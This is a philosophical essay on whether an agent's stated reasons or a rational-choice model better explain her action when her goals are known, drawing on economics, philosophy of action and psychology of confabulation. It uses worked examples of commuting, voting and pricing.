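# Stated reasons or a rational-choice model: which better explains an action when the agent's goals are known

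## The question, and what knowing the goals leaves open

If we know what a person wants, we can explain what she did in two ways. One is to ask her why she did it and accept her answer. The other is to work out which of her options would have served her wants best and, if she took it, explain her action as the rational choice. Much of history, journalism and ordinary conversation relies on the first method, and much of economics relies on the second. The two explanations often agree, as when a thirsty man buys a drink and says he was thirsty. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have all studied the cases where they differ.

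Suppose you know someone's goals and how much she cares about each, and you watch her do something. Is she more likely to have done it for the reason she gives, or because it was the rational thing to do given her goals and circumstances?

An agent's stated reason is the one she gives when asked why she did something, and her operative reason is the consideration that in fact moved her to act. Report accuracy is the probability that the stated reason is the operative one, and model accuracy is the same probability for the reason that a rational-choice model picks out. The question is which probability is higher, though they may both be low. If report accuracy is 0.3 and model accuracy is 0.2, the agent's report is more accurate than the model, although anyone who believed it would usually be wrong. Evidence that people explain themselves poorly therefore doesn't favour the model until someone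 has checked how accurate the model is. Nor does evidence that people choose irrationally show that they know why they chose. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because both methods can identify the operative reason and both can miss it. Which one is higher may also depend on the kind of act.

Ludwig von Mises, whom the Austrian school of economics follows, started from the axiom that human action is purposeful. *Praxeology, Experimental Economics and the Process of Choice* points out that he set aside the process by which people decide and left it to psychology. His axiom therefore gives no particular reason to believe an agent's account of her own choice. This makes it doubtful that the Austrian school would favour stated reasons, though people sometimes assign that answer to it and the rational-choice model to the neoclassical mainstream.

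### What the goals settle, and what they don't

An agent's goals are what she wants and how much each thing matters to her. Taking these as given fixes how she ranks the possible outcomes. It also rules out the easiest way to make any act look rational, which is to invent goals after the fact. An observer who could do that might explain why a man drank petrol by saying he had a taste for it.

On one view of rationality, an agent's goals settle nearly everything else about her action. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, called behaviour "substantively" rational when it suits the achievement of given goals under given conditions. By that definition, the rational action depends only on the agent's goals and her environment. Simon's example is a dieter who wants to meet certain nutritional limits as cheaply as possible. Given the prices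 and contents of the available foods, a standard computation finds the answer, and nobody needs to know anything else about the dieter's mind. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon remarked that a theory of this kind lets economists predict behaviour, correctly or not, without leaving their armchairs.

Simon (1986) argued in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* that the assumption of maximising supplies only a small part of the premises in an economic explanation, and often not the essential part. The rest are assumptions about what the agent values, believes and expects. Knowing an agent's goals tells us what she values, but leaves open what she believed, which options she considered and how she decided among them.

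The most familiar thing that knowing an agent's goals leaves open is what the agent believes. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol with ice in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the case to ask whether he has a reason to drink. Since he wants gin, he should leave the glass alone given the facts, but drink it given what he believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) similarly distinguishes two theories of what agents ought to do. On one, an agent ought to do what would best satisfy her desires in her actual circumstances, and on the other, what would best satisfy them in the circumstances as she believes them to be.

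A rational-choice model explains an act as the best available means to the agent's goals, given either the actual circumstances or the circumstances as the agent believes them to be. An observer who knows that Sam wants gin, and that his glass contains something else, will predict that he pushes it away. If Sam drinks, that observer can't explain why, but one who works from Sam's beliefs can. Sam's own account ("I fancied a gin and tonic, and that's what I thought this was") also explains it.

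The belief-based version is clearly the better explanation here, but it requires the observer to find out what the agent believed. Sometimes she can infer this from what the agent could see or from what the agent did on other occasions. Often the easiest way is to ask, but then the model relies on the agent's own account, which it was supposed to replace.

An observer also needs to distinguish mistaken beliefs from a different kind of failure. Popper (1967), in *The Rationality Principle*, gave the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying desperately to park where there is no space. Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, contrasts this driver with a hurried pedestrian who fails to notice the traffic light and crosses on red. The pedestrian acts sensibly given the road as he sees it, whereas the driver's behaviour doesn't fit his situation and, on Miller's reading,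 results from a psychological mechanism. Both men may have ordinary goals, such as getting to work on time, and an observer who knows those goals can't tell from them which kind of case she is looking at.

Knowing the goals also leaves open which options the agent considered. The rational-choice model in its plain form assumes that agents compare everything they could have done, but real agents compare only the options that occur to them. Chess shows how much this matters, because the goal is public, the rules are fixed and the whole situation is on the board. Simon reported that expert players still search very selectively, seldom looking at as many as 100 branches before a move, and stop when they find a move that is good enough. A player's wish to win therefore explains rather little about why she moved her bishop. The explanation depends on which lines she looked at and what she saw in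 them. If she overlooked a better move, she had no reason for rejecting it, because she never considered it.

The way of deciding can differ from the model's even when the problem is tiny. Simon described an experiment in which people see a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of them X and 30% O, and guess the next one, with a reward for each correct guess. The goal could hardly be clearer, and the best policy is to say X every time, which is right 70% of the time. According to Simon almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern, and end up guessing X about 70% of the time and O about 30%. Since the sequence is in fact random, their guesses succeed at a rate of

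0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

When a player guesses O on a particular trial, a model that assumes she maximises correct guesses using the true odds can't give any reason for that guess. If she says that an O seemed due, and Simon is right that players are extrapolating a pattern, then her stated reason is close to her actual reason, even though it's a bad one.

A person can also arrive at the best option by habit, by copying a neighbour, or by a heuristic, a simple rule for choosing that ignores some of the available information. Her act then matches the model's prediction exactly, but the match doesn't show how she chose it.

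### Good reasons and operative reasons

Most philosophers who write about reasons for action separate the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that move someone to do it. The revised encyclopedia entry *Reasons for Action* (Alvarez and Way 2024) still begins with this distinction. The earlier version of the entry illustrates it with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for a government to impose it. But the government's motive may be that several ministers hold shares in a firm whose drinks contain little sugar. Reducing obesity would then still be a good reason for the tax, but it wouldn't be why the government imposed it, or would be only part of why.

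So "it was the rational thing to do", taken literally, means that there was, on balance, good reason for the act. To compete with a stated reason, the model must also identify the consideration that moved the agent, which in practice means the feature of her situation that made this option come out best. Some models aren't meant to do this. An as-if model is meant to predict what the agent does, without any claim that she reasons that way. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, a paper on how scholars of international relations attribute motives, objects that such a model is designed to be tested on prediction, not explanation. That seems right here, since an as-if model may predict the sugar tax perfectly without showing whether the shares or the obesity figures moved the agent.

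O'Mahoney also borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between an account that makes an act reasonable and one that gives the agent's actual reason. Two accounts make the sugar tax reasonable, but we still have to find out which one gives the actual reason.

Not everything that explains an act is an operative reason, either. Othello kills Desdemona partly because he is jealous, but jealousy is not the consideration he acts on. He believes, wrongly, that she has been unfaithful, and he sees that as counting in favour of killing her. Similarly, someone who says "she only snapped at you because she was tired" may well be right without contradicting whatever reason she gives for snapping.

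Two complications can make a stated reason and a model look further apart than they are. First, people often act for several reasons at once. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hoovers early in the morning because she won't have time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If she mentions only the first reason, her explanation is true but incomplete. Second, reasons can be nested, with each aim serving a further one. O'Mahoney borrows the case of a tariff on cars, where cutting imports from Japan is a means to supporting the price of domestic cars, which in turn helps keep the domestic industry alive, and so on up to the national interest and beyond. One official may cite imports and another the industry's survival, and both may be describing the same motive at different levels.

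### How a stated reason goes wrong

An agent can give a false reason because she is insincere or because she doesn't know the true one. An insincere agent knows her real reason but gives another, as when a bored colleague ends a conversation by saying he has a meeting, or when ministers who own the shares cite obesity. O'Mahoney notes that students of international relations worry constantly about insincerity, especially when a politician appeals to moral values, and that they are usually advised to prefer private documents to public statements. He disputes this advice, arguing that reasons given in private aren't systematically more likely to be true.

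In the ignorant case she says what she honestly believes about herself, and it's wrong. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely explain their own acts without realizing that the explanation is unfounded. In setting up his problem, O'Mahoney assumes that each of us can find our own reasons by introspection and that the difficulty is with everyone else's. If people often don't know their own reasons, that assumption fails, and so do the remedies for lying. A promise of anonymity may get the bored colleague to admit that he was bored, but it can't draw an admission from someone who believes her own account. A diary has the same limit, since at best it records what the writer believed about her motives.

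Knowing the agent's goals gives some protection against both lies and mistakes. If she cites something she doesn't care about at all, the observer can dismiss it. The cases are harder when she cites something she does care about.

### A commuter

An imaginary commuter drives to work and pays £2 a day to park. The charge rises to £9. She could instead cycle or take a free shuttle bus, either of which would take half an hour longer a day than driving. She values that half-hour at £5 and the health benefit of cycling at £2 a day. Nothing else about the three options matters to her, and she knows all these facts.

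After the rise, she leaves the car at home and cycles. When a friend asks why, she says she did it for her health.

The model suggests that the higher parking fee led her to switch to cycling. After subtracting the health benefit from the value of the lost time, cycling costs her a net £3 a day, which is more than the old £2 parking fee but less than the new £9 one. Cycling was just as healthy before the fee rose, and she drove then. But she has no obvious motive to lie to her friend, and health is on her own list of goals, with a price next to it.

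One can take three positions on cases like hers. The first is to trust the model, because people mostly do what serves their goals and are bad at reporting why they do it. The second is to trust the agent, because her goals don't settle what she believed, which options she considered or how she decided, and she was in a position to know. The third is to trust neither, because people misreport their reasons and also choose in ways that no calculation of their best option would reveal.

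## The case for the rational-choice model

The best-known defence of the model comes from the economist Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best line of travel, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates instantly. No player does this, and if we ask one how he decides where to hit the ball, he may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. But Friedman's point was that a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

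Friedman gave little weight to a businessman's statement that he bases his prices on average cost. He thought that asking businessmen what affects their decisions tests an economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians to account for their long lives tests a theory of longevity. A man of eighty-five knows better than anyone what he ate and drank, but he can't tell which of those things kept him alive. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show, though, because a businessman may have thought about his reasons for setting a price, whereas nobody decides how their arteries age.

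### What the businessmen said

Friedman was answering critics of the standard theory of the firm, and *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009) traces many of the essay's ideas to that dispute. According to the theory, a firm that wants to maximize profit expands output until the revenue from one more unit (marginal revenue) equals the cost of making it (marginal cost). Fixed costs, such as rent, don't affect this decision. Similarly, the firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much revenue as his wage, so a rise in wages should reduce employment.

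*Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (1939), by the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, reports on a survey and interviews covering 38 firms, 33 of them manufacturers. Hall and Hitch asked about the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly sales respond to price, and about the relation between price and marginal cost, but had "very little success". Most of the businessmen were vague about elasticity. Many, perhaps most, made no effort even implicitly to estimate it or marginal cost, and most of those who did thought the information had little or no bearing on their prices. John Maynard Keynes said in the same year that most businessmen were surprised to hear that marginal cost should govern their prices, and believed that such a policy would soon bankrupt them. *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013) reprints both the 1939 passage and Keynes's remark.

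The businessmen described a simpler procedure, which Hall and Hitch called "full cost" pricing. Elmar Nubbemeyer, whose dissertation on pricing traces the dispute, writes the rule as

p = (1 + λ)(c + f),

where c is the direct cost of a unit, f is its share of the overheads and λ is the profit margin, often 10%. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 lamps a month at a direct cost of £10 each, and has overheads of £4,000. Each lamp's share of the overheads is £4, so the price is 1.1 × £14 = £15.40. This is a heuristic, since it ignores how many lamps customers would buy at other prices. It can also go badly wrong. If orders fall to 500 and the firm applies the rule mechanically, the overheads come to £8 a lamp and the price rises to £19.80, just when customers have become scarce. The overheads give a profit-maximising firm no reason to do that, because it owes the rent either way.

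Hall and Hitch concluded that firms using the rule would arrive at the most profitable price only by accident. But to explain why prices changed so little, they suggested that each firm expects its rivals to match a price cut and ignore a price rise, so it would lose money by changing its price either way. This explanation assumes that firms maximise profit and, as Nubbemeyer points out, it fits poorly with the managers' statements that they took no account of demand.

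Richard Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, made a similar challenge about employment. He sent questionnaires to manufacturers in the American South, asking what determined how many people they employed and how they would respond to higher wages. They put most weight on demand for their products and little on wages, and said they would rather respond to a wage rise by improving their methods or machinery than by cutting output. Lester concluded that marginal analysis misdescribed how firms hire. Friedman acknowledged in a footnote that Lester had also cited how employment responded to minimum-wage changes in the United States and to an employment plan in Germany, and that only one of the replies to Lester mentioned this evidence.

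Fritz Machlup (1946), in *Marginal Analysis and Empirical Research*, replied that businessmen describe the same behavior as the theory, but in different words. A manager who has never heard of elasticity may know that a 5% price rise would send his largest customer to a rival, which amounts to an estimate of elasticity. Machlup thought that a firm that knew little else about its market could even use its average cost as a clue to elasticity. In his view, a manager was doing what the theory described as long as he tried to make the most profit given his beliefs about costs and demand, even if those beliefs were wrong.

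Machlup used the analogy of a driver overtaking a lorry to explain how a manager could follow the theory without doing its calculations. A full theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and how fast the driver could accelerate, but the driver simply judges the situation and overtakes.

Machlup also distrusted people's memories of their own motives. He thought that people who try to reconstruct why they did something usually produce a rationalisation that makes the act look more sensible than it was. This doesn't fit very well with his other reply, that a manager's words can be translated into marginal analysis. If they can, the manager's report is accurate and the economist has only restated it, whereas a rationalisation made up afterwards contains nothing worth translating. Perhaps some reports should be translated and others dismissed, but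 then we need a way to tell which is which, because an economist who chooses whichever treatment saves the theory can defend it against any report. Friedman, who was on Machlup's side, complained that he came "perilously close to presenting the theory as a pure tautology".

Later surveys gave some support to both sides. Nubbemeyer reports that more than thirty studies between 1939 and 1960 found firms pricing by adding a margin to their costs. But in a 1960 survey of 139 Danish firms, most started from full cost and adjusted the price for demand and competition as a last step. In another survey, more than 80% of 110 American firms with a reputation for good management tended to vary their margins to reflect factors that matter in marginal analysis. I think this is the best evidence for Machlup's view.

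Suppose the lamp-maker works out a price of £15.40 and then charges £13 because a competitor has opened nearby. "We add 10% to our costs" is a true description of his procedure, but an interviewer who records only that formula would miss the reason he charges £13.

Two decades later, Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, judged the dispute a draw. Textbooks still taught marginal analysis, and researchers were still trying to replace it. He also made a concession that matters more for explaining one person's action. His theory of overtaking predicts that fog will slow traffic, but it offers only a presumption about how fog will affect a particular driver, Mr X, and evidence about him can overturn that presumption. One reason is that drivers differ. Knowing Mr X's goals removes some of that uncertainty, but we may still not know how confident he is or how well he thinks he can see.

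### Why a model might do better than the agent

Friedman gave a reason to expect good choices even from people who can't explain them. A firm whose methods happen to bring in high profits will grow, and a firm whose methods don't will lose money until it closes or someone props it up. He accepted that the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour might be habit or chance. The Oxford economist Roy Harrod had argued in 1939 that competition could eliminate the less profitable rules of thumb, although, as Nubbemeyer notes, he didn't say how this would work or under what conditions. Practice can similarly improve a billiard player's shots, because he sees every miss and can correct his aim.

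This argument is strongest where people make the same choice many times, learn the results quickly and suffer the consequences of their mistakes. It should apply to a grocer pricing bread or a taxi driver choosing a route. It applies much less to someone choosing a career, who may do it twice in her life and never learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

Even where the argument works, it shows only that people tend to do what serves their goals, not that they do it for that reason. Friedman himself suggested that one could predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, even though leaves have no reasons. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, reports that most readers take Friedman's essay to treat theories purely as instruments for prediction. On that reading,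 the essay makes no claim about why anyone acts. Hoyningen-Huene disagrees with this reading and points to a passage in which Friedman describes science as finding a simple structure beneath deceptive appearances. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, questioned the claim that the truth of a theory's assumptions is largely irrelevant. Their truth clearly matters to anyone who wants to know the reason someone actually acted on.

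An observer can test a rational-choice model on new cases. Suppose a commuter began cycling when the parking charge rose to £9, and cycling costs her a net £3 a day. The model predicts that she will cycle whenever parking costs more than £3 and drive whenever it costs less, so she should go back to driving if the charge falls to £2.50. If she cycles for her health, whatever parking costs, she should keep cycling. Her stated reason, given once and after the fact, commits her to very little unless someone asks what she would do at £2.50, in which case her answer is just as testable as the model's prediction.

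Friedman thought the profit-maximising model had passed countless tests of this kind. He admitted that the evidence was scattered through memoranda, articles and monographs and was extremely hard to document, so his readers had to take much of it on trust.

The model's defenders can also argue that incentives distort what people say more than what they do. A commuter can easily tell a friend that she cycles for her health, and he may think better of her for it. Changing how she travels to make the same impression would be much harder, since cycling takes half an hour of her day. Economists mostly use this point to infer what people want. To find out whether shoppers would pay extra for free-range eggs, for example, they look at which eggs shoppers buy rather than asking them. When we already know the agent's goals, we don't need that inference, so much of the argument no longer applies. But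 the commuter may still credit the wrong one of her goals. She cares about both her health and the £9, and may name health because it sounds better.

### The model outside business

Steven Landsburg's popular book *The Armchair Economist* (1993) applies the model to nearly everything people do. It begins, "Most of economics can be summarized in four words: 'People respond to incentives.'" His first example is the seat belt. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, which weakens the incentive to drive carefully, so the model predicts that people who wear one will drive less carefully. Landsburg cites research from the 1970s by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American car-safety rules had led to more accidents but made each one less dangerous to the driver, so that about as many drivers died as before.

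Hardly any drivers would give their seat belt as a reason for taking a bend too fast. If Peltzman was right that belts led people to take more risks, the incentive changed how they drove without appearing in their own explanations. But his result hasn't held up well. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts save lives and found no significant evidence that drivers compensate by taking more risks. Even if drivers did compensate, the belt might change how they feel without being a consideration they act on.

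In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. We can apply physics to its circuits, study how its program works, or assume that it wants to win and will find the best move. He called the last method the intentional stance, and he thought that people use it on each other all the time. As he explained in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), we work out what an agent in a given position ought to believe and want, then predict that it "will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs".

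Dennett imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth by tracking its particles. The Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is on his way home with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. He is right, and the Martian, who needed an enormous calculation to get the same answer, can't see how he did it. Dennett inferred that the Earthling had relied on a real pattern in human behaviour. On his view, having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way, so the model does more than mimic a mind from the outside, which is all the formulas do with the billiard player.

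I think this helps the model, but less than it first appears. The Earthling got his prediction by listening to what the Gardners said, so the example hardly shows that we should ignore people's statements. We also can't always use the intentional stance to work out which of two reasons someone acted on, when both would make sense of the act. Someone who cycles for her health and someone who cycles to avoid a £9 charge both further their goals in light of their beliefs.

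In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson (2018) argue that our minds have evolved to hide selfish motives from us and supply more creditable ones in their place. They reason that we gain both by acting in our own interest and by not looking selfish, and that we can deny a selfish motive most convincingly when we are unaware of it.

Simler and Hanson apply this to medicine, where people say that they go to the doctor to get well. In the RAND health insurance experiment, which began in the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned American families to more or less generous insurance plans. Those with free care used a good deal more of it but on average ended up hardly any healthier. Simler and Hanson infer that people also want medical care as a way of showing and receiving concern, much as a child with a grazed knee wants a kiss. They may be right, but the result is also what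 we'd expect if patients want only to get well, as they say, and are mistaken about which treatments work.

Most of the motives that Simler and Hanson describe are goals that the agent wouldn't list. If we already know her goals, including any wish to be seen to care, we know the motives they work hardest to uncover. Their argument still suggests that when an act serves two of her goals, she will tend to name the one that sounds better.

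### Goals added afterwards

The main objection to the model is that its users can add goals after the fact, like the petrol drinker's supposed taste for petrol. This is especially easy with hidden motives, since the agent's denial doesn't count as evidence against them. Political scientists have debated this problem for decades in connection with voting.

Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, treated voting as a choice with costs and benefits. In the usual notation, the net reward from voting is

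R = pB − C,

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is how much the voter would gain if her side won, and C is the cost of voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012), in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, estimated that an average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose that a win would be worth $10,000 to her and that voting costs her $5 of time. Then pB is about a sixtieth of a cent. For voting to be worth $5, she would have to gain $300 million from the result. About 130 million Americans voted anyway.

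William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, added a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen and similar rewards:

R = pB − C + D.

With a large enough taste for duty, voting is rational for anyone. But if the only evidence that someone has this taste is that she voted, the equation fits whatever she does. If she votes, D, the value she places on duty, must be more than $5, and if she stays at home, it must be less. Brian Barry (1970) made a similar complaint in *Sociologists, Economists and Democracy*. Riker and Ordeshook avoided simply inferring duty from the vote by using surveys that asked people about their sense of civic obligation. They found that people with a stronger sense of it voted more. This is a real test, but it relies on what people say they care about.

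The same thing happened in the theory of the firm. Machlup conceded that economists had revised their models by letting firms pursue goals besides profit. Friedman discussed cigarette makers during the Second World War, when their costs rose and the government controlled their prices. Firms in perfect competition would have cut their output, but the cigarette makers increased theirs substantially. He attributed the increase to each firm's desire to keep its market share and protect its brand. He said that people would doubtless have predicted this, and perhaps they would have, but the claim would be more convincing if someone had recorded before the war how much the firms cared about market share.

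The rational-choice model can be tested when the agent's goals are fixed in advance. Suppose we know before an election that a voter called Ruth values doing her civic duty at $8, a win for her side at $10,000 and the time it takes to vote at $5, and that nothing else about voting matters to her. Her vote is very unlikely to decide the result, so the model predicts that she will vote for a net reward of about $3. If the authorities close the nearest polling station and voting would now take $12 of her time, the model predicts that she will stay at home. If she votes anyway, the prediction is wrong, and we can't rescue it by deciding afterwards that her sense of duty was worth $13.

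With the goals fixed, the model also implies that duty is Ruth's reason for voting when it costs $5. She would stay at home if she felt no duty to vote, but she would still vote if she had no interest in the result. If Ruth says that she voted to keep the other candidate out, her stated reason conflicts with the model's explanation.

The model and Ruth's stated reason would have agreed if her goals had been different. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan 2007) points out that a voter may care how the result affects everyone else. Suppose Ruth thinks the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, and she values a dollar to a stranger as much as two cents to herself. The result is then worth $600 million to her, and a one-in-60-million chance of deciding it is worth $10. That gives her a good reason to vote even if she feels no duty to do so. Attributing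 this concern to her only after the election would not help explain her vote, but if we knew about it beforehand, the model would support her stated reason.

Even with Ruth's goals fixed, an observer can still rescue the model in one way, by adjusting her beliefs. If Ruth thinks her vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the election, then her selfish interest in the result is enough to make voting worth $10 to her, and a belief-based model will also explain her vote as an attempt to keep the other candidate out. But an observer who makes up that belief after Ruth has voted is doing what Barry objected to, only inventing a probability instead of a taste. The observer should ask Ruth before polling day what she thinks the chance is, and stick to her answer afterwards.

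## The case for the agent's own account

An observer who asks Ruth how likely she thinks her vote is to decide the election already relies on what she says about her own mind. He could also ask her why she plans to vote. People who would trust her answer argue that she doesn't have to infer her reasons from evidence, as he does, so she may know them even when he can't.

Philosophers call the special standing of such answers first-person authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes four things this may mean. It may mean that people's beliefs about their own minds are especially secure, that people learn about their own minds by a method nobody else can use, that they have a special relation to their attitudes because they form them, or that others should presume they are right. Only the first bears directly on how accurate people's reports are, since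 someone could have her own method for learning her reasons and still get them wrong as often as other people do.

### Knowing without looking

The classic defence of the agent's authority is G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to ask for the agent's reason. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts a man whose reason for leaving a lecture is that he needs coffee with house lights that go out because a fuse has blown, which is a cause but not a reason.

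Asking an agent why she is doing something doesn't apply if she doesn't know she is doing it. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh imagines a gardener who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer, he can only express surprise, but if she asks why he is spraying the lawn, he can say that he wants to kill the weeds. An observer who knew only what was in the bottle might waste time looking for a reason the gardener would want to kill his grass.

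Anscombe held that we know our intentional actions without observing ourselves. As Speaks explains, she compared this to how we usually know where our limbs are. We don't go by a tingle in the knee to tell that it is bent. Lam (2026), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, draws the contrast more sharply by counting even our sense of our own limbs as a kind of observation. A woman who is rescuing a cat doesn't learn what she is doing from feeling her arms move.

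This authority covers reasons as well as intentions. Suppose you hear a knock and open the door. You know about the knock from hearing it, but you don't need to observe yourself to know that you opened the door because of it. But if a doctor taps your knee and your leg jerks, you know only from observation that the tap caused the jerk. On Speaks's reading, Anscombe's account implies that someone who acts intentionally knows without observation both what she is doing and why.

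Singh takes Anscombe's view further. On his reading, a reason for acting is whatever makes sense of the action from the agent's own perspective, so agents can't have reasons that are hidden from them. Someone who says "I don't know why I did it" may have acted from an unknown cause, but Anscombe denied that he had a reason he didn't know about, even if a psychoanalyst later persuades him to accept one. Singh thinks Anscombe would also have to deny that someone can sincerely cite one reason when he acted on another.

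If that is right, a sincere answer about an intentional act is almost bound to be accurate, but largely because of what Anscombe means by a reason. Suppose the commuter sincerely thinks of her cycling as a way to stay healthy, but would have kept driving if parking had stayed at £2. Anscombe, as Singh reads her, seems committed to saying that the commuter cycles for her health. Someone who wants to know what made her switch will still say it was the parking charge. Speaks raises self-deception as a counterexample to Anscombe's account and sees no way to answer it.

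Agents can also be wrong about what they are doing. A man who presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it does, he has made ten copies intentionally. Schwenkler (2015), in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, denies that agents always know without observation what they are intentionally doing. But this only slightly weakens the case for stated reasons, because the man still knows why he is pressing so hard.

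Anscombe's own account also allows an observer to challenge a stated reason. She held that someone can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. Suppose a doctor convinces the commuter that the traffic fumes on her route cancel out any health benefit. If she accepts this and cycles the next day as usual, she isn't doing it for her health, or at least not only for that. Anscombe discusses a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and who says that he was only doing his job. She asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. If he could, nobody could challenge an excuse like this one.

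Sometimes an agent knows something about her act that a list of her goals would not reveal. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it by accident. Under a rational-choice model, he let go to save himself, because letting go served his goal and he believed that it would. The climber would say that he never meant to let go, and he would be right. According to Singh, Anscombe thought no causal link between wants and movements could show what an act was done for. We can want to hear the climber's account without accepting that view, but he would have every motive to give the same account if he had let go on purpose.

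### Reasons and influences

Many psychologists think experiments have shown that people don't know their own reasons. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, replies that the experimenters have confused a person's operative reason with whatever led her to treat it as a reason, such as her mood, her upbringing or an advertisement. The smell from a bakery may make a passer-by hungry and so lead him to buy a loaf, but the smell isn't his reason for buying it.

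In Sandis's example, Professor Moody believes he grades essays purely on merit, but his grades vary with his mood. On a bad day he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though on a better day he might have found it imaginative. Moody is wrong to think his judgement is reliable. But if he says he marked the essay down because the reference was pedestrian, he is correctly reporting the consideration he acted on, even though his mood explains why he thought it was pedestrian.

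Sandis blames the confusion partly on the word "reason". BSE, a brain disease, can be the reason for a cow's death, but it would be absurd to call it the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the colour of a box may be the reason why someone chose it without being her reason for choosing it. A psychologist who asks people for "reasons" and then marks them wrong for leaving out causes is judging their answers against a different question from the one they were asked.

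We can test this on an experiment that Sandis takes from Vance Packard's book about advertising, *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). The Color Research Institute gave housewives three boxes of detergent to try for a few weeks and asked which was best for delicate clothing. The boxes were different colours but held the same detergent. The women complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and many said the detergent in the blue box left their clothes looking dirty. They thought the detergent in the third box was wonderful.

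Suppose that one of them, Joan, then buys the third detergent and says she chose it because it is gentle and gets her clothes clean. We know that these are the only things she wants from a detergent. A model that uses the actual facts can't explain why she picked this box, because all three would have served her equally well. A model that uses her beliefs gives the same explanation she does. The colour of the box misled her about the detergent, but her report of why she bought it seems accurate.

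We could check by showing Joan proof that all three boxes contain the same thing and offering her the blue one at a small discount. If she takes it, her belief about the detergent had led her to prefer the third box, as Sandis says. If she still pays more for the third box and now says that the powder dissolves better, we should suspect that she would have bought it whatever she believed. Sandis accepts that a stated reason would not explain the choice in a case like that. But he also claims that the existing data confirm that packaging affects people by changing their beliefs, and Packard's description of this experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The women reported different beliefs about the three detergents, but nobody corrected those beliefs to see whether their preferences would change.

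The same test matters more in Sandis's example of Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from an unconscious bias against women. Sandis thinks Frank's report is accurate as far as it goes, and points out that whether someone discriminated on purpose may matter legally. But if Frank saw Maureen's better typing score and promptly decided that experience mattered more, it would seem that typing speed had never motivated him.

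Sandis defends only the claim that people know their reasons at the moment they act, and he allows that they may forget or deceive themselves soon afterwards. He also accepts that people sometimes invent a reason when they had none, as under hypnosis. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes jumping back before he was aware of having seen a snake, and says that if asked why, he would have answered that he thought he'd seen one. Sandis suggests that Gazzaniga may not have jumped for any reason at all. If so, a rational-choice model that explains the jump as an attempt to avoid a bite is wrong in the same way as Gazzaniga's own answer.

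### What invented reasons might reveal

Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, doubts that Sandis can explain away the most famous of these experiments. Shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings, mostly preferred the ones on the right, and then praised the fabric. Keeling finds it odd to suppose that they saw differences between identical stockings from the start. But she thinks even invented reasons give some support to the idea that we have a special way of knowing our real reasons.

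Her argument starts from the observation that when people make up an explanation for an attitude, they tend to offer a reason for it rather than a mere cause, such as a bias or a character trait. In studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people still made up reasons for their attitudes after the experimenters told them that no one would ever read what they wrote, so they can't be doing it only to avoid embarrassment.

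People seem to invent reasons more readily for themselves than for others. In one study, people described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained how both sides had behaved. A stranger then explained the same behaviour from their description. The people involved gave more reasons and fewer background causes than the strangers did. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has tested the claim directly, but she thinks studies like this one make it likely.

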